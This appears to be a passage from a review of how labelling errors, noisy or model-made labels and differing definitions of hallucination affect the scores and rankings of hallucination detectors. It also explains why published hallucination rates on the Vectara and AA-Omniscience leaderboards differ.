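Nahum and colleagues removed one of these advantages. They had four language models, each with four prompts, judge whether the text in 160 examples from each of four TRUE datasets was consistent with its source. They averaged the resulting probabilities into a single verdict for each example. Two of the researchers then labelled the examples where this verdict differed from the original label. They saw these examples in random order, without the original label or the models' verdict, and discussed any disagreements afterwards.

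| Dataset | Kind of text | Models disagreed with the label | Label wrong, according to the experts | Lower bound for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | news summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | replies in a dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | factual claims | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

MNBM comes from the annotations by Maynez and colleagues, so even a founding dataset of the field seems to have a substantial share of doubtful labels. In one example from BEGIN, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016. The reply "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labelled "inconsistent", and the experts changed the label. This correction accepted an answer that had wrongly been marked as an error, whereas most corrections to RAGTruth went in the opposite direction.

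The percentages imply that the experts sided with the models in 84 of 182 conflicts, or 46%. In the study by Atasoy and colleagues, the adjudicators sided with the models in 83% of the conflicts where the two models agreed with each other. Hiding the models' verdicts may explain part of the difference, but the later study also used newer models and different data.

When the models' average probability for a verdict was above 95% and the original label was different, the label was wrong more than two thirds of the time. A team with little money for experts could have them check those cases first. The experts also disagreed with each other, but their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after they discussed their differences.

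The corrected labels changed the ranking of nine models. GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, which moved it from third place to first. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model trained on the original labels of the same datasets, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second place to eighth.

GPT-4 was one of the four models used to select labels for review, so it benefited when the labels that conflicted with their combined verdict were reopened. GPT-4o was not one of the four, and its AUROC still rose from 0.81 to 0.91, though it is closely related to GPT-4 and may well make the same judgements. The size of such gains is a poor measure of how good the models are. The four models' combined verdict matched 71.6% of the original labels and 84.7% of the corrected ones, but settling each conflict by coin toss would have raised the figure to 85.8% on average. The case for the corrections depends on the experts'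 blind reading, not on the higher scores.

### Ambiguous items as a separate outcome

The studies so far label every reopened case either hallucinated or acceptable. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, allowed a third result. They gathered 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each paired with a document that may or may not support it, and had four language models check them. When at least one model disagreed with a statement's label, they used other prompts to test whether that model's reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 cases for people to inspect.

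Two annotators read the model's reasoning in each case and judged whether it was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If both found it correct and beyond debate, the team counted the original label as wrong. If both found it clearly incorrect, the team counted the error as the model's. After a further round to remove the annotators' own mistakes, the team classed all other cases as ambiguous.

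| Outcome | Cases | Share of the 344 |
|---|---|---|
| original label wrong | 117 | 34% |
| ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| model wrong | 68 | 20% |

The annotators judged more of these conflicts to be ambiguous than to be clear labelling errors, even though they had read an argument for the model's side. A study with only two outcomes would have had to count each ambiguous case in favour of either the model or the original label.

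In the largest group of ambiguous cases (37.7%), the document gave incomplete or indirect information, such as only part of a person's name when the statement gave all of it. Another 29.6% involved vague or ambiguous wording, 20.1% involved outside knowledge and 10.1% involved rounding. In one case, a reader had to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Bao and colleagues would probably call that connection benign, while annotators following the TRIVIA+ guidelines might reject it.

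Together, the wrong and ambiguous labels make up 16% of the 1,749 statements, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying this rate to the original benchmarks. They had already used a language model to filter out statements that were too vague to check. In a separate test on 100 statements from RAGTruth, the filter kept only 15.

Their corrections also went in a different direction from those in RAGTruth-Enhance. The number of statements labelled as supported rose from 872 to 897, while the number labelled as unsupported fell from 869 to 693, mostly because the team set ambiguous cases aside. Among the 100 RAGTruth statements in the final collection, the supported group stayed at 50 and the unsupported group fell from 50 to 43, with seven labelled ambiguous. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found hundreds of missed hallucinations in the same dataset. The samples are not comparable, since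 one consists of selected single statements and the other of whole answers. The choice of model used to pick the cases also matters, because a strict model mostly turns up hallucinations that annotators missed, while a lenient one mostly turns up acceptable statements that they rejected.

The rankings changed again when Seo and colleagues removed the ambiguous cases and corrected the errors. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth among nine systems, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. On the ambiguous cases alone, scored against their original labels, o1 had an average F1 of 9.4 out of 100, below the 13.5 of the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Seo and colleagues suggest this is because benchmarks label such cases differently. How the cases were selected is probably a larger cause, because a case could enter this group only if a capable model had disagreed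 with its label and given a plausible reason. Other capable models are likely to disagree with the same labels, so their low scores on these cases are not evidence of poor judgement.

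## Experiments that score and train detectors on wrong labels

Re-annotation can show that a dataset contains wrong labels, but not how much harm they do. To measure the harm, some researchers replace some trusted labels with wrong ones and measure how a detector's score changes. Others keep the same answers but take the labels from a different source. Wrong labels in the training set change the detector itself, while wrong labels in the test set change only its measured score.

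### Random flips in the test labels

Suppose that a detector is right about a share A of the answers, and that someone picks a share *n* of the answers at random and flips their test labels. The detector matches the new label if it was right and the label stayed the same, or if it was wrong and the label flipped. So

measured accuracy = A(1 − *n*) + (1 − A)*n* = *n* + A(1 − 2*n*)

Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the test labels in TRIVIA+ and rescored five detectors. A plain judge had an accuracy of 0.749 against the human labels. The formula predicts 0.749 × 0.85 + 0.251 × 0.15 = 0.674 after the flips, and the measured accuracy was 0.664. The one-point gap is unsurprising, because chance in which labels were flipped would typically have moved the result by about half a point even if the test set had contained all 3,224 answers in the dataset, and by more if it was smaller.

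| Detector | Accuracy on human labels | Predicted after 15% flips | Measured after 15% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain judge | 0.749 | 0.674 | 0.664 |
| judge with three examples in its prompt | 0.738 | 0.667 | 0.656 |
| judge with a machine-improved prompt | 0.718 | 0.653 | 0.648 |
| fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.659 | 0.605 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.757 | 0.680 | 0.578 |

The formula assumes that a detector's verdicts stay the same when the labels change. It works for the three judges, which answer yes or no, but fails for the fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT, which return a score that a threshold turns into a verdict. Chen and colleagues tuned this threshold on the test labels, and seem to have tuned it again for each set of labels. The published accuracy and F1 imply that SelfCheckGPT flagged about 40% of the answers when scored on human labels and about 69% when scored on flipped ones.

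Randomly flipping labels is fairly harmless when the detectors' verdicts are fixed. If 15% of labels are flipped, a perfect detector has a measured accuracy of 0.85, a coin toss still has 0.50, and the gap between any two detectors shrinks to 70% of its true size, but their order stays the same on average. Anyone who knows the flip rate *n* can also estimate a detector's true accuracy from its measured accuracy. For the plain judge, (0.664 − 0.15) / 0.70 gives 0.734, close to its accuracy on the human labels.

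### Labels that share the detector's mistakes

People and models tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of answer. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues made three more sets of wrong labels alongside the random flips:

- *Weak supervision*: a language model labels every answer.
- *Dissenting worker*: the researchers pick an annotator at random and restore all of that person's labels that the final label had overruled. They add further annotators until 15% of the labels are wrong.
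- *Dissenting label*: they restore overruled labels at random, whoever gave them, again up to 15%.

Suppose one annotator rejects every inference, including "closed on Mondays". The dissenting-worker scheme would bring back all of these rejections together, like the errors produced by a gap in one person's training, while the dissenting-label scheme would bring back a few of them, mixed with other people's mistakes.

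The formula for random flips needs one more term to cover these cases. Let *s* be the share of answers on which the detector and the label are both wrong. With only two possible labels, two wrong verdicts always match. The detector and the label are both right on a share A − *n* + *s* of the answers, so

measured accuracy = A − *n* + 2*s*

If the detector's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels, *s* is (1 − A)*n* and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The measured score is higher than the true one when the detector repeats more than half of the mistakes in the labels (*s* > *n*/2).

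The next table applies this to the judge with three examples in its prompt. The last column follows from the published accuracies.

| Test labels | Accuracy | F1 | Share of the wrong labels that the judge also got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| human | 0.738 | 0.692 | |
| random flips | 0.656 | 0.613 | 23% |
| dissenting label | 0.684 | 0.636 | 32% |
| dissenting worker | 0.716 | 0.682 | 43% |
| weak supervision | 0.930 | 0.929 | 88% |

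The judge is wrong about 26% of the answers, so about 26% of random label flips should affect answers it got wrong. The overruled human labels fall on those answers more often, so they lower the judge's score less than random flips do. This supports the suggestion by Chen and colleagues that annotators dissent on hard cases, where detectors also go wrong.

The model-made labels raised the F1 of the judge under test from 0.692 to 0.929. Only 74.9% of those labels were correct, which is exactly the plain judge's accuracy, and the labels came from the same prompt as the plain judge's verdicts. The labels are almost certainly those verdicts. The judge under test was the plain judge with three examples added. By the formula, the labels and the judge under test were both wrong on about 22% of all answers. If their mistakes had been independent, the measured accuracy would have been about 0.62 instead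 of 0.930.

Chen and colleagues' figure of 15% for all four kinds of noise can't be right for these labels. If 15% of the labels were wrong, a detector's measured accuracy could be at most 15 points above its true accuracy, so this detector could score no higher than 0.888.

As in RAGTruth-Enhance, F1 can rise because more answers carry the label "hallucinated", which makes a flag more likely to count as correct. The plain judge flags about 47% of answers, compared with 35% under the human labels. The fine-tuned model's F1 rose from 0.663 on human labels to 0.708 on model-made labels, while its accuracy fell from 0.727 to 0.685.

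### Word overlap and the length of the answer

Labels based on word overlap share mistakes with a different group of detectors. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al.) scored published detectors twice on the same answers, once with ROUGE-L labels and once with labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge. It also tested three baselines that use only the length of the model's answers. The table shows AUROC and rank for six of the nine methods on Mistral-7B's answers to Natural Questions.

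| Method | What it measures | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer length | number of tokens | 0.934 (1st) | 0.634 (6th) |
| eRank | spread of the model's internal activity | 0.925 (2nd) | 0.678 (2nd) |
| Eigenscore | consistency of internal activity | 0.873 (4th) | 0.669 (3rd) |
| perplexity | how unlikely the model found its own words | 0.852 (5th) | 0.584 (7th) |
| semantic entropy | variety of meanings among sampled answers | 0.836 (6th) | 0.729 (1st) |
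| length-normalized entropy | average uncertainty per word | 0.718 (7th) | 0.645 (4th) |

When answers are labelled using ROUGE-L, counting tokens scores higher than every published detection method. ROUGE-L gives long answers lower scores whether or not they are true, so the label "hallucinated" partly reflects length, and any method that responds to length scores well. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, raised the AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

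The paper's headline drop of "up to 45.9%" is the fall in perplexity's score from 0.852 to 0.584, divided by the lower score. Divided by the original score, the drop is 31%. But guessing scores 0.5, and perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing, so by that measure the headline figure, if anything, understates the loss.

Mistral's long answers make this an extreme case. When Llama-3.1-8B's prompt included five examples of short answers, perplexity's average detection score was 0.783 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.784 with the judge's labels. Semantic entropy scored slightly higher with the judge's labels.

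The human check of disputed answers found that the judge makes mistakes too. Answer length also has some power to predict the judge's labels, with an AUROC above 0.6, perhaps because models tend to ramble when they are wrong. A detector that responds to length may therefore be picking up a real sign of error, but it should have to outperform a token count before anyone concludes that it detects more than length.

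### Training on wrong labels

In training, random and systematic mistakes ought to have different effects. Let *p* be the probability that an answer of a given kind is hallucinated. If the trainer flips a share *n* of the labels at random, the share of such answers labelled "hallucinated" becomes

*n* + (1 − 2*n*)*p*

When 15% of labels are flipped, a *p* of 0.3 becomes 0.36 and a *p* of 0.7 becomes 0.64. Both stay on the same side of one half, so a detector with enough examples would still learn the right verdict for each kind of answer, though more slowly. If the labels instead call every true addition a hallucination, *p* for those answers goes from 0 to 1. The detector then learns to flag them, and more data labelled this way increases its confidence in the wrong verdict.

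This is consistent with a 2022 study of text classifiers by Dawei Zhu and others, which Chen and colleagues cite. In that study BERT, an older language model, performed well despite random label errors but badly when automatic labelling introduced systematic ones. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test for hallucination, fine-tuning Mistral-7B on each version of the TRIVIA+ training labels and scoring every resulting detector on the same human test labels.

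| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| human | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| weak supervision | 0.643 | 0.701 |
| dissenting worker | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| dissenting label | 0.632 | 0.684 |
| random flips | 0.631 | 0.732 |

Every kind of noise lowered F1 by two to three points. The paper's introduction states that systematic noise, "as opposed to random", hinders detection significantly, but the results section reports no significant difference between the two, and the table supports this. Random flips produced the lowest F1 and the highest accuracy, and the four F1 scores under noise are within 0.012 of each other. Differences that small mean little, because each scheme has only one score and the threshold was tuned on the test set.

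The model-made labels lowered F1 the least, although about a quarter of them were wrong. This can happen because the plain judge has an F1 of 0.694 on this test, higher than the model fine-tuned on human labels, so a detector that learns to imitate the judge is imitating a better detector. At best, it will perform as well as the judge and make the same mistakes.

Noisy labels on the examples in the prompt barely changed the judge's score, most likely because the judge hardly used the examples, right or wrong. It scored 0.692 with three human-labelled examples, between 0.685 and 0.692 with three noisy ones, and 0.694 with none. Chen and colleagues call such methods more robust because they use only a few labels. But the team drew the examples from answers on which the judge and the label disagreed, and flipped labels cause many such disagreements. If the flips also reached the validation set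 from which the examples were drawn, about a third of the candidates would have had a wrong label, and there would have been about a 70% chance that at least one of the three examples did.

The same doubt applies to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), which tests CES, a detector that compares answers with a reference distribution built from labelled ones. Its developers randomly flipped between 0.1% and 50% of those labels in 80 combinations of model and dataset, and the AUROC on unflipped test labels barely changed. They conclude that a judge that is right 80–90% of the time is safe to use. However, labels contain no information when 50% of them are flipped at random. Since CES did almost as well with those labels as with unflipped ones, it was getting little from the labels in the first place, and the gap between CES and its own unsupervised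 version was indeed small. Random flips also don't reproduce the errors of a judge that always rejects the same kind of answer.

### Learning how the data were made

A detector can learn the wrong patterns even from a dataset with mostly correct labels. HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, prompted GPT-3.5 to write incorrect answers and uses them as its hallucinations, which make up half of its 20,000 examples. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same Mistral model separately on HaluEval and on two datasets of hallucinations that models produced without being asked to, one of which was the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

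| Dataset | Hallucinations | Plain judge, F1 | Fine-tuned model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | prompted | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth | natural | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| TRIVIA+ | natural | 0.694 | 0.663 |

Fine-tuning improved on the judge's score by 17 points on HaluEval and five on RAGTruth, but not on TRIVIA+. The gap on HaluEval can't be explained simply by its errors being easier to spot, because the judge should then have come close to a perfect score too. Chen and colleagues also used a separate language model to plot the texts by similarity. HaluEval's prompted hallucinations stood apart from its other answers, while natural hallucinations were mixed in with acceptable ones.

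The score of 0.996 is suspiciously high. A model told to hallucinate sometimes writes something true, and an answer meant to be correct can contain an unintended error. Because the labels reflect how each answer was produced, a detector of false statements would lose points on those answers, while a detector that recognizes the style of prompted text would not. Training on HaluEval and scoring on natural hallucinations would test this directly, but Chen and colleagues leave comparisons across datasets to later work.

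Detectors can take a different shortcut on RAGTruth. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) studied detectors that use a model's internal activity. One of them, ReDeEP, tracks how much the model draws on the supplied text and how much on its own memory. On Llama-2-7B's answers, its AUROC was 0.732 over the whole of RAGTruth, but 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions, which is worse than guessing.

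The overall score can be higher than all three task scores because AUROC also compares answers from different tasks. Annotators marked 86% of Llama's business descriptions as hallucinated, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A detector will get most of these comparisons right just by giving business descriptions higher scores. Dubanowska and colleagues built a "naïve classifier" that flags every business description and nothing else. It scored 0.712, compared with 0.704 to 0.746 for the published methods they tested it against. The prompts for business descriptions contain JSON data, and a simple probe of the model's activity could identify that task perfectly.

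Detectors that read the text can also score very differently from one task to another. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trained a small text classifier on RAGTruth's human labels and reports an overall F1 of 79.2% on RAGTruth's test portion. The F1 was 88.5% on business descriptions, 70.2% on questions and 59.7% on summaries, so the overall score is a misleading guide to how well the detector checks summaries. All four scores measure agreement with annotators who, as later readers found, missed many hallucinations.

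Detectors that have learned such cues should fail on other data, and these mostly did. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Their AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. A linear probe fell from 0.795 on RAGTruth to 0.514. The two datasets may also have differed in what counted as a hallucination, but that can't fully explain the drop, because the same kind of probe also did poorly within RAGTruth, where the annotators followed one set of guidelines. It scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on tasks that were not in its training data.

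Chen and colleagues saw a smaller decline when they moved ReDeEP from RAGTruth to TRIVIA+. Its F1 score fell from 0.630 to 0.535 with one version of Llama and from 0.612 to 0.531 with another. Flagging every answer in TRIVIA+ would give an F1 score of about 0.52.

### Training on a judge's labels

Few teams can pay people to label thousands of answers, so many detectors are trained on labels from a language model. Kovács and Recski compare their detector, LettuceDetect, with Luna, an earlier detector trained on GPT-4's labels. Luna's F1 on RAGTruth is 65.4%, nearly 14 points lower than LettuceDetect's. The two detectors also differ in their underlying model and training answers, and only LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth itself, so the gap does not measure how good GPT-4's labels were.

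In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained detectors on a model's internal activity at every word of an answer, using labels from GPT-5 mini. They checked GPT-5 mini's labels against human labels on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA.

| | Human: incorrect | Human: correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini: incorrect | 869 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini: correct | 4 | 897 |

The judge agreed with the human labels 95.3% of the time, but almost all of its mistakes were correct answers marked as wrong. It rejected 8.5% of the answers that humans had labelled correct and missed 0.46% of the errors they had labelled. The wrongly rejected answers were typically hedged or incompletely phrased. A detector trained on such labels could learn to treat cautious wording as a sign of hallucination.

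The 8.5% was calculated after a filter removed 147 of the original 2,000 answers. GPT-5 mini rechecked every answer it had first labelled hallucinated, this time using its own knowledge, and the team discarded the answer if the second verdict was "factual". If people had labelled all 147 correct, the judge's first pass would have wrongly rejected about 20% of correct answers. The filter probably makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes disputed answers from both the training and test sets, up to a quarter of the answers on SQuAD. The reported scores therefore come from an easier set of answers than a detector would face in use.

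GPT-5 mini must wrongly reject a smaller share of correct answers on TriviaQA's plain trivia questions than on TruthfulQA, some of whose gold answers are doubtful. On TriviaQA, it labelled only 406 of 5,362 test answers from Llama-3.3-70B (7.6%) as hallucinated. If it had wrongly rejected 8.5% of correct answers there, it would have labelled more than 406 as hallucinated even if Llama had made no mistakes. But even a 3% error rate would mean that about 150 of the 406 labels were wrong, because false labels make up a larger share of the total when real hallucinations are rare.

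Fujikawa and Sato then tested whether their results depended on the judge. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 relabel 3,600 test answers, without retraining the detectors. The two judges agreed on 94.1% of the answers, with an average kappa of 0.86. Average AUROC fell slightly for all seven detectors, by 0.013 to 0.024, and their ranking did not change. With web search added for doubtful answers, only two nearly tied detectors swapped places.

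The small losses might mean that the detectors had learned GPT-5 mini's labelling patterns. But the largest loss was for a probe that had little opportunity to pick up those patterns, because it learns to predict semantic entropy, not the judge's labels. Retraining the detectors on Sonnet's labels would be a better test.

The detectors also worked fairly well on new questions. When the team trained on three question sets and tested on the fourth, their own detector lost 3.6 points of AUROC on average and 12 in the worst case, scoring between 0.78 and 0.91. Dubanowska and colleagues got a worse result on a harder test, in which they moved detectors between tasks as different as describing a restaurant and answering a question. Here, all four sets contain short factual questions, the same prompt produced the answers, and the same judge labelled them under the same rule. A detector trained on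 one set of trivia questions seems to work on another, but there is much less reason to expect it to work on summaries.

### Wrong labels and different definitions

A systematic labelling error and a different definition of hallucination can produce identical labels. Suppose a dataset marks every true statement that isn't in the source as hallucinated. Those labels are wrong if outputs are judged by factual correctness, but right if they are judged by faithfulness to the source. Nothing in the dataset shows which standard applies, so anyone who claims that label noise harms a detector is assuming a standard for which labels are correct.

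In the TRIVIA+ experiments, the standard is faithfulness as judged by a majority of annotators, and the four schemes deliberately depart from it. The ROUGE-L labels are also best described as noise, because some of them are wrong under every definition in use. They reject additions, as a strict faithfulness rule would, but they also pass wrong answers that share words with the reference and penalize "elevation" when the reference is "relief".

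Other differences in this section come from how hallucination is defined. Janiak and colleagues count a refusal as a hallucination. *CHORD* (2026), which describes another detector trained on a judge's labels, groups refusals with correct answers to avoid confusing admitted uncertainty with confident error. When Llama-3.1-8B was given examples of short answers before the SQuAD questions, it refused 924 of 4,150. About 82% of its responses were hallucinations under Janiak and colleagues' rule, and about 59% would be under the rule in *CHORD*.

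Fujikawa and Sato provide two more examples. They call a long answer hallucinated only if at least 10% of the names and other entities checked in it lack support. An answer with 13 such entities, the median for the smaller of their two models, passes with one unsupported entity and fails with two, whereas most datasets would fail it for one. When they changed judges, AUROC fell by far the most on biomedical questions, by 0.04 to 0.06, where Sonnet accepted many partly correct lists that GPT-5 mini had rejected. Neither judge was obviously mistaken, because they differed on whether a partly correct list counts as a wrong answer.

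Some corrections both fix wrong labels and set aside ambiguous items, on which people's definitions differ. When Seo and colleagues did both, o1's F1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4, but the combined gain doesn't show how much each step contributed.

The distinction matters because random noise shrinks the gap between two detectors, while a new definition of hallucination can reverse it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers add something true that is not in the source, but are otherwise correct. Two detectors are each right about 810 of the other 900 answers, but one flags all 100 disputed answers and the other flags none. If the labels measure factual correctness, the first detector scores 81% and the second 91%. If they measure faithfulness to the source, the same verdicts give the first 91% and the second 81%.

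None of these experiments trained the same detector under two definitions and scored both versions under each. That would take fairly little work with answers that already have both kinds of label. If one set of labels were a randomly corrupted copy of the other, the detector trained on the clean set should do better on both tests. If the two sets followed different definitions, each detector would probably beat the other on the kind of labels it was trained on.

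## Observation of published hallucination rates

In late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a hallucination rate above 10% on Vectara's public leaderboard and 81% on the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. Vectara, which sells hallucination detectors, had models summarize articles and counted the summaries that departed from the text. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on difficult factual questions without supplying any text, and counted wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers both leaderboards under the heading "Factuality and Truthfulness", although a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

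Valjakka and colleagues varied their prompts one condition at a time, but these publishers did not, so a reader has to compare the task, the labels and the arithmetic behind each rate to explain why two rates differ.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara gives each model an article and asks for a summary no more than a fifth as long. The prompt forbids outside knowledge and says "Do not infer", so the test uses a strict standard of faithfulness. A summary of the museum notice that added "closed on Mondays" would break the instruction. Vectara labels the summaries with its own detector, HHEM, which scores each one between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara doesn't explain whether HHEM also rejects sound inferences.

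The first version of the leaderboard, from 2023, used about 1,000 mostly short articles. The best models' scores eventually became close together, so Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual for a processor. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate at the relaunch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

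Vectara takes the higher rates as confirmation that the new test is tougher. That is probably partly right, since rates rose with article length and complexity. But HHEM may also make more mistakes on long technical texts, and the announcement reports no human check of the new labels. Vectara also changed the prompt and switched from an open version of HHEM to a commercial one, so the articles are not the only difference between the old and new tests. The announcement ends by offering HHEM and a "Hallucination Corrector" for sale, and high rates help to sell both. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to want human labels.

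### How the detector's errors affect the rates

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared the open version of HHEM with human labels. Several of them work for Vectara, which makes HHEM, so their unflattering results are more credible.

Let *h* be the true share of a model's summaries that contain a hallucination, *s* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* the share of sound summaries that it flags by mistake. Then

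measured rate = *hs* + (1 − *h*)*f* = *f* + *h*(*s* − *f*)

If a detector flags a share *s* of hallucinated summaries and a share *f* of faithful ones, even a perfect summarizer would have a measured hallucination rate of *f*. When *s* and *f* are the same for two models, the measured gap between their rates is the true gap multiplied by *s* − *f*. Balanced accuracy, B, is the average of *s* and 1 − *f*, so *s* − *f* equals 2B − 1. The table applies this formula to HHEM-2.1-Open's results on whole summaries.

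| Human-labelled summaries | Balanced accuracy | A true gap of 10 points would appear as |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact (older models) | 76.6% | 5.3 points |
| TofuEval (meetings) | 69.4% | 3.9 points |
| RAGTruth (news) | 64.4% | 2.9 points |
| FaithBench | 52.6% | 0.5 points |

The FaithBench figure is unfairly low because disagreements among detectors, including HHEM, determined which articles went into that dataset. The RAGTruth figure is more worrying because Vectara had trained HHEM on other answers from RAGTruth.

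The version of the detector that Yu and colleagues tested on RAGTruth++ found only 27% of the hallucinated answers, though it produced no false positives. The commercial version may be better, but if it performed the same way on the leaderboard, a published rate of 3.3% would mean that about 12% of summaries contained a hallucination.

### Human-labelled examples for the judge

Tamber and colleagues propose a replacement called FaithJudge. A language model judges a summary using other models' summaries of the same article as examples, with hallucinations marked by people. For each FaithBench article, they gave the judge nine of the ten annotated summaries and tested it on the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method that used no examples.

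Those scores exclude summaries that people had labelled benign (containing an addition that world knowledge supports) or questionable. The team also reports the judge's results on them.

| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| consistent | 203 | 27 (13%) |

Even with nine annotated examples, the judge flagged benign additions inconsistently. It flagged 421 of the 750 summaries, or 56%. The human rate is 53% if only unwanted content counts and 73% if all three categories do. The judge's rate is close to 53% partly by chance, because it missed 74 summaries with unwanted content and flagged 99 without any, and these errors partly offset each other.

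FaithJudge's ranking of ten models was also closer to the ranking from human labels than that of Vectara's existing leaderboard. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered 6 differently from the human labels, and the leaderboard ordered 16 differently. A random ranking would differ on 22.5 pairs on average. The comparison somewhat favours FaithJudge, because it judged the same articles as the annotators, while the leaderboard normally uses a much larger set.

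The published rates depend heavily on the choice of judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's 511 responses, which included summaries, answers to questions and business descriptions.

| Model that wrote the answers | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
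| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

All three judges ranked Llama last. But o3-mini's hallucination rate on the same answers could be 5.7% or 18.4%, depending on the judge, so the ranking is much safer to quote than the rate.

FaithJudge can't simply replace HHEM, because it needs human annotations for every article and Vectara would have to pay for thousands. Most of its current examples come from RAGTruth, so it may also miss the same kinds of hallucination as RAGTruth's annotators did.

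### Three denominators

The next difference is arithmetic. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines the other 10.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | 30/100 | 30% | the main rates in Stanford's study of legal tools |
| questions answered | 30/90 | 33% | HalluLens; Vectara's leaderboard, for summaries |
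| questions not answered correctly | 30/40 | 75% | AA-Omniscience |

Each rate is a reasonable measure. The first is the chance that the model answers a question wrongly, the second is the chance that an answer it gives is wrong, and the third is how often it gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

Excluding refusals from the hallucination rate favors a model that refuses the hard cases. For this reason, Vectara publishes each model's answer rate and includes only models with an answer rate of at least 95% in its chart of the leaders. A model that refused 5% of the articles and hallucinated on 3.3% of the rest could still have a rate as high as 8.1% over all articles, if it would have hallucinated on every one it refused. FaithJudge instead counts a failure to produce a meaningful summary as a hallucination.

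### AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. If *c* answers are correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect, and the model declines *a* questions, their two main measures are

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

GPT-5 was right on 39% of the original 6,000 questions. Its hallucination rate of 81% is the share of the other 61% that it answered wrongly. It was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions, which is still a lot but far less than 81%.

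Models have improved quickly since then. The best net score was 4.8 when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the same version with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A harder set of 3,000 questions has since replaced that version, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46.

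The missing figures can be estimated from the published ones. Fable answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered 22% incorrectly. Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it answered about 59% correctly.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 59% | 68% |
| wrong, of all questions | 5% | 22% |
| wrong, of answers graded correct or incorrect | 7% | 24% |
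| wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 11% | 69% |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon guesses less and has the lower error rate by every measure. Fable's error rate is about three times Carbon's in the third row and six times in the last.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose the model with 60 correct answers is updated and now gets 85 right and 12 wrong, and declines 3. It makes fewer than half as many errors, but its hallucination rate rises from 75% to 80%. A model that declines everything has a rate of zero. In September 2026, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original version of the benchmark, 1%, while the most accurate models were all much larger. The net score only partly corrects for this, because a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of 36 in the first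 results.

The labels use a version of factual correctness, judged against a short gold answer. A language model marks each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. It accepts an answer that gives an acronym and also expands it, so adding true information is not penalised. It marks "I am not aware" followed by two possible names as not attempted, so a guess accompanied by an admission of doubt does not count as incorrect, much as under definitions based on confidence. Outdated answers presumably count as incorrect. Jackson and colleagues think it fair that older models lose points on recent facts, and fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information from 2025.

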